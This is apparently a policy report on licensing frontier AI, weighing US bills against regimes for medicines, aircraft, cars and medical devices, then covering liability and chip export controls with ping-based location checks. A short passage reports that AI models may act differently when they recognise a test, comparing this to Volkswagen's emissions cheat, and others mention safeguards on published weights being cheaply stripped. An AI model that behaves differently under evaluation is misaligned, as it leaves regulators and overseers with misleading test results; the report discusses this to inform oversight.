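David Sacks, the adviser who opposed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. If approval cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and staff, it would take 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one.

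Exempting smaller companies would address much of this. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Office of Rep. Obernolte defends the July bill by saying that it ties duties to large spending on AI research and spares smaller innovators. A growing company's costs would still jump when it crossed the threshold, which is an argument for introducing the duties in steps.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic's private draft is hard to reconcile with its public support for strict rules. An exemption for small companies does not address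 this form of capture.

A better defence is to take the drafting of standards away from the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other groups in asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry group NetChoice objects that audits under the discussion draft could expose trade secrets. Rules like those in Illinois on how auditors handle confidential documents would reduce that risk.

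### Delay and published weights

Reviewing a useful model before release delays access for its customers, including security teams that could use it to fix software flaws before attackers find them. The holds of 2026 lasted only a few weeks, but they are weak evidence of how long a statutory review would take, because officials dealt with only two companies and published no reasons. A licence could let vetted organisations start using a model before the review ends, as they did with GPT-5.6.

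Published weights are a harder case, because a regulator that approves them by mistake can't recall them. Anyone can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat, so a licence to publish weights should depend on how the model behaves without those safeguards. Such a licence would be much harder to get, so some useful open models would never be released.

An American licence would not stop a developer abroad from publishing a comparable model. Licensing therefore protects against harm that one person could cause with a single copy of a model only until the first unlicensed model with that ability appears. It is more effective against harm that requires large amounts of hardware, because the government can also control who rents the chips.

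### Weak tests and political pressure

The value of a licence depends on the quality of the test required to get it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the July FRONTIER Act, argues that the necessary tests "don't exist yet", because experts can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It concludes that the government should license several private testers, who would develop the science of testing quickly and keep revising it.

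The same fact supports other conclusions. A sceptic could say that a regulator with poor tests will block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, at great expense. Someone more worried about catastrophe could say that a developer that can't show its model is safe shouldn't release it. Who is right depends on how large the possible harm is.

Tests can find specific dangers that a developer can then fix before release, so they are useful even when they do not prove a model safe. A sensible licence would rely on tests to find these dangers and on conduct standards to cover what tests miss. It would also expire, so that the regulator could examine the model again with better methods.

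Officials with discretion over licences could use them to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Third Way notes that under the present informal system, the White House ultimately decides which models companies may release. The risk of favouritism is a good argument against unlimited discretion, but it applies more strongly to this system than to a statute with published criteria, written reasons and a deadline.

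The bills would not remove the danger. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, block a release. Congress could give that power instead to a board whose members serve fixed terms, or make an emergency order lapse after, for example, 14 days unless a judge extends it.

### One model under three bills

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all three bills finishes training a model on 31 March 2029, when all the duties already apply. It wants its researchers to use the model from 1 April and the public to have access from 1 June. Assume that testing takes 45 days under each bill, that the MONITOR Act's regulator needs another 60 days to decide, and that its approval covers release but not internal use.

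If the tests find nothing serious, they end on 16 May. Under the MONITOR Act the company then applies for approval and gets it on 15 July, six weeks after the planned public launch. Under the SAFE AI Act the launch can go ahead on 1 June as planned, but the researchers have to wait until 16 May to use the model. Under the revised FRONTIER Act the launch and the researchers' access both stay on schedule.

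Suppose the testers find that the model will break into hospital networks if a user phrases the request cleverly. The developer needs 30 days to improve the safeguards, and a second round of tests takes as long as the first.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, no problem found | 1 April | 16 May | 1 April |
| Release, no problem found | 15 July | 1 June | 1 June |
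| Internal use, problem found | 1 April | 30 July | 1 April |
| Release, problem found | 28 September | 30 July | 1 June, unless the government blocks it |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding standard that the model could fail, so officials would have 16 days between the end of the tests and the launch to stop it. Under the July version, a state or federal attorney general had to ask a court for an order. If the revised bill works the same way and the judge rules on 10 June, the model will have been public for nine days. The order could still shut down a commercial service, after nine days of possible attacks, but it would come too late if the weights had been published.

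Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have kept the flawed model off the developer's own systems. Under the other two, the developer's researchers and their agents would have been using it for 45 days before the testers found the problem.

The MONITOR Act delays release the longest, entirely because of the 60 days assumed for the decision. A regulator that decided in 14 days would approve the harmless model on 30 May, two days before its planned launch. To do that reliably, it would need enough staff to start reading the test results before the application arrived.

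## Comparing AI rules with those for medicines, aircraft, cars and other products

Governments have long made companies show that dangerous products are safe, and supporters of AI licensing often cite this experience. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, called in October 2026 for an approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in America. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. But not every dangerous product needs approval before sale, and the regimes that require it have had serious failures.

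### Medicines

The United States made drug approval mandatory after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed over 100 people (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 then led the country to require proof that drugs work.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, describes how companies test new drugs. After animal tests, the company tries the drug on people in three phases. In Phase 1, which usually has fewer than 100 participants and lasts several months, the company looks for a safe dose. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years, and in Phase 3, as many as 3,000 take it for one to four years. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the endpoints, which are the outcomes the trial will measure. The company runs the trials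 and holds the evidence, but the FDA can demand the data and inspect the company's records.

*Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 7.9 years from the first clinical trial to approval for biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that American startups developed on their own. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA at about a billion dollars. His figure falls between the median of $708 million and the mean of $1.31 billion that Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated for 38 drugs approved in 2019, in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. Most of this pays for other drugs that failed. The median direct cost of a successful drug was $150 million, slightly less than the $174 million estimated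 earlier for the chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

A large AI developer could therefore afford trials on this scale, but the delay would be a bigger problem than the cost. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, competitors could match the model with a thirty-sixth of its training compute by the end of a two-year trial.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how drug approval can fail. Merck sold it from 1999 to 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. The company withdrew it after a trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Reports of the main earlier trials had left out some heart attacks and deaths, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

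Regulators could have found the danger of Vioxx sooner. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used the records of British family doctors to compare patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. The link was clear in data from the first two years of sales, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn. The usual warning system relies on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which miss over 90% of serious reactions. An AI company that runs its own model could do much better if it searched its logs for signs of harm and told the regulator what it found, but a company that publishes its model's weights has no logs to search when others run the model.

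Even honest trials miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action. Faster approval leaves more harms to discover after a drug is on sale. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved through an accelerated route later needed a safety action, usually a new warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

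Regulators often approve a drug on condition that the company keeps studying it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 31% of these commitments five years later. An AI regulator that approves a model on condition of further tests would need the power to suspend that approval if the developer misses the deadline.

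### Aircraft

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that aviation industry leaders championed the first American certification law, in 1926, because they thought the industry could not grow without federal safety standards. High-profile accidents later made the standards much stricter.

A manufacturer now applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. The company and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them, and the company then does analyses, ground tests and flight tests. It needs a separate approval for its factory, and every aircraft gets its own certificate. The process takes about five years for an airliner. Developing an all-new airliner, including the tests, typically costs more than $10 billion.

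The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This arrangement contributed to the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design, so the review concentrated on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail surface about four times as far as first planned, and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know how much Boeing had expanded MCAS.

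The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after false readings from a single sensor on each flight triggered MCAS, part of the flight-control software. The crashes killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

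An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The draft SAFE AI Act avoids delegation by putting government evaluators inside the companies. The 737 MAX also shows the danger of reviewing only what a developer says has changed. An AI licence should require a new review whenever a developer gives an approved model more autonomy or access to new tools, even if its weights stay the same.

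Some of aviation's methods would work well for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's software rules, which require thorough documentation and outside validation, as a model for AI transparency. It adds that AI differs because it may gain unforeseen capabilities and pose risks during development. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers aviation most useful as a model for incident reporting, and cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reports from liability and create independent investigators. After the Hugging Face break-in, such investigators could have published the causes for other developers without deciding who was liable.

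Aviation regulators have not worked out how to certify AI. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) concludes that traditional certification is inadequate for opaque and unpredictable systems. Standards bodies have so far concentrated on less critical uses, such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance.

### Cars

An American car maker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards, and doesn't need the government to approve it. The standards specify, for example, how well the car must protect a crash-test dummy. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys some cars and tests them itself. If a company finds a safety defect, it has five working days to report it and must repair the cars free of charge.

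This adds almost no delay and costs the government little, but it depends on the company admitting that a problem is a safety defect. The company holds the warranty claims and engineering files that would show one. In some General Motors cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Company engineers had known about the switch problem for about a decade before the recall of 2.6 million cars began in 2014. The company's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. The regulator had twice considered the complaints and decided against a formal investigation.

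David Sacks has attacked proposals for an AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers and register cars. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the argument that models would wait in long queues for testing while China adopted no such constraints. Kahn responds that regulated industries can stay competitive, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, and that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than America's.

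Restaurants are good evidence against the claim that regulation leaves only a few large companies, but not against the objection about queues, because a kitchen inspection takes only hours. Cars are a better counterexample, since manufacturers can sell them without waiting for approval. The objection therefore applies to FDA- or FAA-style approval, not to safety regulation in general.

Recalls have also become easier as cars have come to depend on software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them an update over the internet. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers even faster.

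### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, and the standard fee was about $24,000 in 2025. Class III devices, which could cause severe harm, normally need full approval based on clinical evidence. The FDA aims to decide on those within 180 days, and the fee was about $540,000, not counting the cost of the trials.

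The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the process with imaginary software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to draw blood. The developer tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites to show that it is 98% accurate. A test on 750 patients would measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval of frontier models, notes that the FDA has approved over 800 devices that use AI. This is good evidence that officials can assess AI with a defined purpose, but weaker evidence that they can assess a general-purpose model, which has no single task on which to measure its accuracy.

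The most useful idea for AI is the predetermined change control plan. In it, a company lists the software changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, though a new use still needs approval. An AI developer could get similar permission for routine updates. Suppose its plan allows any update that completes no more than 20% of a fixed set of hacking tasks. The developer could immediately release a version that completed 18%, but one that completed 31% would need a new review.

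Without a firm limit, the equivalence route can let unsafe products onto the market. The FDA cleared a metal hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, without a clinical trial because it judged the implant equivalent to earlier ones. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. About one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. A series of small AI updates could cause the same problem if the regulator compared each version only with the one before.

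### CE marking and the Cyber Resilience Act

The CE mark on a toy or a machine is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU law. The law sets general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. If a manufacturer follows the official standards, its product is presumed to comply. For most products, the manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment itself, keeps a technical file for the authorities and can start selling. Riskier products need a check by a notified body, usually a private company that a government has authorised. The manufacturer pays for this check, which often takes more than a year for a high-risk medical device.

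The AI Act applies this system to high-risk uses of AI, and lets most providers assess their own compliance. It doesn't require a CE mark for general-purpose models, whose providers have the separate duties described earlier.

The French company PIP exploited the weakness of this arrangement. It filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew in advance when its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, would inspect the factory, and staff hid the evidence before each visit. By the time French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

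In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing of AI instead of a regulator under White House control. The European system is a large working example of that approach. It limits political interference, but the PIP case shows that auditors also need the right to inspect unannounced and income that doesn't depend on the company they inspect.

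The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends CE marking to software and connected devices from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, fix weaknesses and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

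The Act treats most products as low-risk and lets manufacturers assess those products themselves, but it sets stricter procedures for some components, including processors with security functions. An AI chip that could prove its location would probably be one of these components. Its maker would then have to keep repairing that function for years after the sale. A model that customers use only as a cloud service would mostly fall outside the Act.

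### Compliance built into the product

Some rules rely on a device inside the product to enforce them. Regulators tested whether Volkswagen's diesel cars met limits on nitrogen oxide emissions by running them through a known sequence of speeds in a laboratory. From 2009 the company sold cars with software that detected the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

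Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the fraud in 2015, and it has cost the company more than €30 billion. The EU has since added road tests.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 suggest. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheat deliberately, but a model might learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could unknowingly submit misleading test results. In both cases, regulators have to supplement planned tests with measurements from ordinary use.

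Speed limiters are simpler because speed is easy to define and check. The EU requires lorries to have limiters that hold them to 90 kilometres per hour. Lorries also carry tachographs, which record speed and driving time, but some drivers have held a magnet against the sensor to make a moving lorry appear parked. The owner of an AI chip would have the same physical access to the device, and possibly a much larger financial reason to tamper with it. Unlike a lorry's speed limit, a limit on each chip's speed could also be offset by adding more chips. Twenty thousand chips at half speed can do about the same work as ten thousand at full speed, so a regulator would have to limit the whole cluster.

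Controls on chemical precursors apply to the ingredients of a dangerous product, much as rules on chips apply to the ingredients of an AI model. A 2006 American law put cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which criminals use to make methamphetamine, behind the pharmacy counter. Buyers must show identification and may buy no more than nine grams in 30 days. Criminal groups responded by sending many people to many pharmacies. Small American laboratories became less common, but Mexican producers switched to other ingredients and supplied the market instead.

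AI developers could get around hardware rules in similar ways, by dividing a training run among cloud providers or using chips made in a country that does not cooperate. They could also give a false business purpose, as the bomber did before the 2011 attacks in Norway when he registered a farm and bought fertiliser in its name. An identity check alone would not have caught him, and it would not catch a company that lied about why it was renting chips.

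### Where the comparison holds

| Product | Can tests measure the harm before sale? | Does it change afterwards? | Can the maker recall it? | Can one unit cause mass harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Common side effects yes, rare ones no | No | Yes, apart from doses already taken | No |
| Airliner | Mostly | Yes, with approval | Yes, by grounding | Yes, hundreds of deaths |
| Car in the US | Mostly | Increasingly, through software | Yes, but some owners ignore recalls | Rarely |
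| Medical device | Yes, for a defined use | Software often does | Yes, but implants need surgery | No |
| Digital product in the EU | Known weaknesses only | Yes, constantly | Often, through an update | Rarely, but a shared flaw can affect millions |
| Chemical precursor | Yes | No | Hardly | In bulk, yes |
| Frontier model | Known dangers, in part | Yes, and users can alter published weights | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public | Yes |
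| AI chip | Speed yes, the effects of its use no | Little, apart from its built-in software | With difficulty, especially abroad | Rarely on its own |

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that large general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's Class III medical devices and more novel, and that their risks may be just as severe. It recommends requiring approval before a model goes on the market, and a second approval for high-risk applications built on it. Developers would carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, so the FDA's methods may miss unexpected capabilities and risks to society as a whole.

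The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications of AI, where officials can check whether a product is safe and does its job. It warns that applying the approach to the underlying model raises potentially intractable problems. Carpenter and Ezell explain some of them. Drug regulators know what they are approving, because a molecule stays the same, and they know most of the ways it can cause harm, such as liver damage. Anyone with the weights of an AI model can modify it, and nobody has a complete list of the harms it could cause. Testers may look only for dangers they have already imagined, as banking regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An unreleased model can also be stolen, whereas an unapproved drug poses little danger while it is in storage.

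These objections are weaker against tests for a few known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because a regulator can define those dangers in advance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes a middle position. It calls medicine and aviation useful examples of what mature oversight could look like, although AI changes quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure.

Carpenter and Ezell also say that one reason drug companies cooperate is that they earn the most from new products, so they need the regulator's goodwill for the next approval. The same should be true of a leading AI company that releases several models a year. But this incentive would not restrain a startup that publishes the weights of its only model.

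The comparison fits AI chips better in one respect, because a chip changes little after sale and an inspector can test a sample from the factory. But the danger depends on what customers do with thousands of chips, so certification could show only that a security function works as described, not that customers will use the chips safely.

Any of these regimes would also need far more staff than AI regulators have. The FDA had a budget of around $8 billion in 2023, about half of it from industry fees. That is more than 500 times CAISI's budget, though the FDA also regulates food and oversees thousands of companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that the comparison with aircraft may stop fitting, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for stricter rules than the FAA's.

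### Liability instead of approval

A government could let companies sell AI without approval and make them pay for the harm it causes. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) finds that strict liability is easiest to apply when a person uses an AI system purely as a tool. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system and its user plan an action together.

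The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a patient injured because of a cyberattack on a hospital might have a case against the model's developer, but Hugging Face would not. The EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive that would also have helped people injured by AI to prove their claims.

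Liability has the advantage that lawmakers don't have to predict every harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules made in advance can't anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises the opposing case, that regulation can prevent injuries instead of merely compensating for them. It also reports an argument that AI is hard to control once it exists, but no harder than other technologies to regulate during development.

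The threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would gain a net $400 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers demanded safeguards before offering cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers' influence extends only as far as the developer's liability. Insurers would also need to be able to pay a $50 billion claim.

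Proving a defect is another obstacle. A crash investigator can identify a faulty ignition switch, but it may be impossible to find the design defect that made a model behave badly, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that liability has a vital role in technologies such as self-driving cars and consumer robots, but is a weak way to govern the development of frontier models.

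Approval and liability can work together. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a proposal to protect certified AI from most lawsuits and hold companies strictly liable for harm from uncertified AI. Developers would then have a reason to seek certification even if the law didn't require it. But a developer could mislead the regulator, as Boeing did during the certification of the 737 MAX. A developer should therefore lose its protection if it withheld or misstated evidence that could have changed the regulator's decision.

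## Controlling who buys AI chips and checking where they are

Export controls, which require a government licence for certain chip sales abroad, are the oldest rules on AI hardware. Officials can use them to stop a sale, but have few ways to find out where a chip ends up once it has gone abroad. Congress is therefore close to requiring checks on chips that companies have already sold.

### How the controls work

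Whether an exporter needs an American licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination and its buyer. Since October 2023 the main measure of performance has been the chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some slower chips that are fast for their size also need one, because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones.

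The rules also cover advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because its factories use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without BIS approval.

A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a light check, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse nearly every application, while case-by-case review has them weigh each sale on its merits. A government can therefore make the same rule much looser by switching from the first policy to the second, without changing the list of controlled chips.

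### American policy since 2022

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links, and a year later the government dropped the link test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, making it well suited to inference. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of around 220,000 H100s, before the United States imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025. Because the performance limits are published, chip makers can design chips that stay within them, so officials have to keep revising the limits.

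Policy became less consistent in 2025. In January the Biden administration set limits on AI chip exports to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration withdrew them before they took effect. In July it lifted restrictions on selling the H20 chip to China, but China then restricted imports of it.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. For each product, a company may send China at most half the computing power it sells in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first.

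| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Above the 2023 limit of 4,800? | Below the 2026 ceiling of 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | No | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | 16,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200, of the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Yes | No |

Since then Beijing has held back the trade more than Washington has. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. The Chinese government had let some in, and several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

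The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026 with a new BIS rule, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes as the agency's biggest step on technology controls in Trump's second term. Until then, a Chinese developer could usually rent American chips in a data centre outside China without anyone needing a licence. The rule closes that gap, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

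### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have supplied more than half of China's AI compute.

The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they specifically claim that $510 million worth reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other case concerns the Singapore cloud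 company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggled chips has been detected, and it considers rates from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at a rate of 10%.

As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and the amount each one sells. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. The analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000. Zakaria's estimate and Epoch AI's dealer estimate both draw on the same 2024 study for CNAS, so the three figures support each other less than independent estimates would.

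Customs records provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips. Customs figures from two countries often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for determining where goods come from, but a sixfold gap is large. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses trade and ownership records, finds that restricted Nvidia chips are still reaching China, including through purchases by universities.

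Chips are almost certainly being smuggled on a large scale, but the total could be less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate or more than twice as much. The central estimate is only slightly larger than the reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong, which have about the same rated speed as H100s. If Beijing admits those chips, they could therefore add almost as much compute as all the smuggling so far.

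### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's data centres and found equipment containing about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since some chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

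Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and had delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November 2026.

Jensen Huang's account of smuggling has changed. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went, and in 2025 Huang was still saying that there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denies giving the executive sensitive information or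 selling restricted chips to any customer that Nvidia believed was diverting them, and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

That last claim is probably true, but the affair also shows why a government can't leave the job to the seller. Nvidia had a financial reason to believe its customer. If the reports of the paused investigation are right, the regulator did no better. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asks both how Huang put national security at risk and "why our government let him do that".

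### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification would give officials evidence that does not depend on the seller's trust in a customer. The leading method is to send a chip a signal, or ping, and time the reply. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and records a matching public key, which lets others check the chip's signature.
2. The exporter enters the chip's serial number and permitted location in a registry.
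3. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
5. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.
6. Whoever runs the system compares the result with the registry.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The calculation relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

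maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer because part of the route might use radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

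Suppose a chip has to stay in Singapore, and a landmark server there times its replies. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 through fibre.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a signal. A chip that answers in 30 milliseconds may still be in Singapore. Its owner can also add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by defeating the signature, for instance by extracting the secret key.

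With several landmark servers, the system can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap. The accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An extra delay of a third of a millisecond moves the estimate by about that much. The method can easily tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but might not tell it from Johor, across the strait in Malaysia.

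Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is unreliable for locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

### What it would cost and how well it would work

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judges possible tracking methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, explains that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The report also considered satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, inventory software, video inspections and having customers mail chips in for checking, all of which fall short on security.

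The CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports using pings as the routine method, as long as the simulations covered realistic conditions. CSET expects the whole system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

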